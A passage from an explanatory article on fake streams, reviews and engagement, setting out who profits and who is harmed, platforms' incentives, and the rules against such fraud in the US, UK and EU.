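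The service may even gain, because the bots have subscriptions. Spotify passes on roughly two-thirds of its music revenue. If all the services Smith used did the same, and he spent the whole $1.3 million on subscriptions, they kept about $430,000 of it. Amazon earned $3.75 from the refunded purchase in the review example and would collect its share of any extra sales. Shoppers who buy a worse product lose out, as do honest sellers with fewer reviews. On video sites, advertisers can end up paying for fake views. In the chart case, the manipulation hurt the bettors on the other side and the artist whose song lost first place.

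Platforms can also report more users and activity when they count fake accounts. These benefits reduce the incentive to look hard for fakes, but they don't show that a platform tolerates fake accounts. Music Business Worldwide reports that in June 2026 a US judge threw out a lawsuit over claims that Spotify had let billions of fake plays count toward the totals of Drake and other artists. Platforms also have reasons to act, since artists, advertisers and customers may leave if they stop trusting the numbers. Deezer, a French streaming service, estimates that up to 85% of the streams of fully AI-generated songs on its platform are fraudulent.

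### Laws on fake reviews and engagement

Since October 21, 2024, a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule in the United States has banned writing, selling or buying fake reviews. It also bans selling or buying "fake indicators of social media influence", such as followers, likes or views from bots, if the person knew or should have known they were fake and the purpose is to misrepresent someone's influence commercially. The FTC could already act against such practices as deceptive. In 2019 it settled with Devumi, a company that had sold fake followers and views, for $2.5 million, but suspended most of that because Devumi's owner couldn't pay. The new rule lets the FTC seek civil penalties for a first offence, up to $53,088 per violation at the 2025 rate. In December 2025 the FTC sent warning letters to ten companies.

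Even a small chance of such a penalty would matter to a small attacker. In the shop example, a 1% chance of paying the maximum once adds $531 to an expected cost of $1,344. But the rule may not cover every attack. Fake clicks that only train a recommender never appear as a public count, so it is unclear whether they are "indicators". The rule also doesn't require platforms to check the reviews they host.

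In the United Kingdom, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act has banned submitting or commissioning fake reviews since April 6, 2025. It also requires platforms and other businesses that publish reviews to take reasonable and proportionate steps to prevent and remove fake ones. The Competition and Markets Authority can impose fines of up to 10% of global turnover without going to court. Its first eight cases under the Act, in November 2025, concerned pricing and sales tactics, not reviews. It had already investigated Google and Amazon over fake reviews under the older law and obtained commitments from both. In January 2025, Google agreed to put warnings on the pages of UK businesses that boost their ratings with fake reviews, and that June, Amazon agreed to penalize sellers and reviewers who take part.

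In the European Union, consumer law has banned fake reviews and endorsements, including fake likes, since May 2022. Traders who claim that reviews come from real customers must take reasonable steps to check, and national authorities enforce these rules. The Digital Services Act also requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, including those from fake accounts and automated manipulation, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The European Commission's first fine under this act, against X, covered its "verified" badge, advertising records and researchers' access to data, but not fake engagement. The proceedings against TikTok over the Romanian election address manipulation of a recommender more directly.
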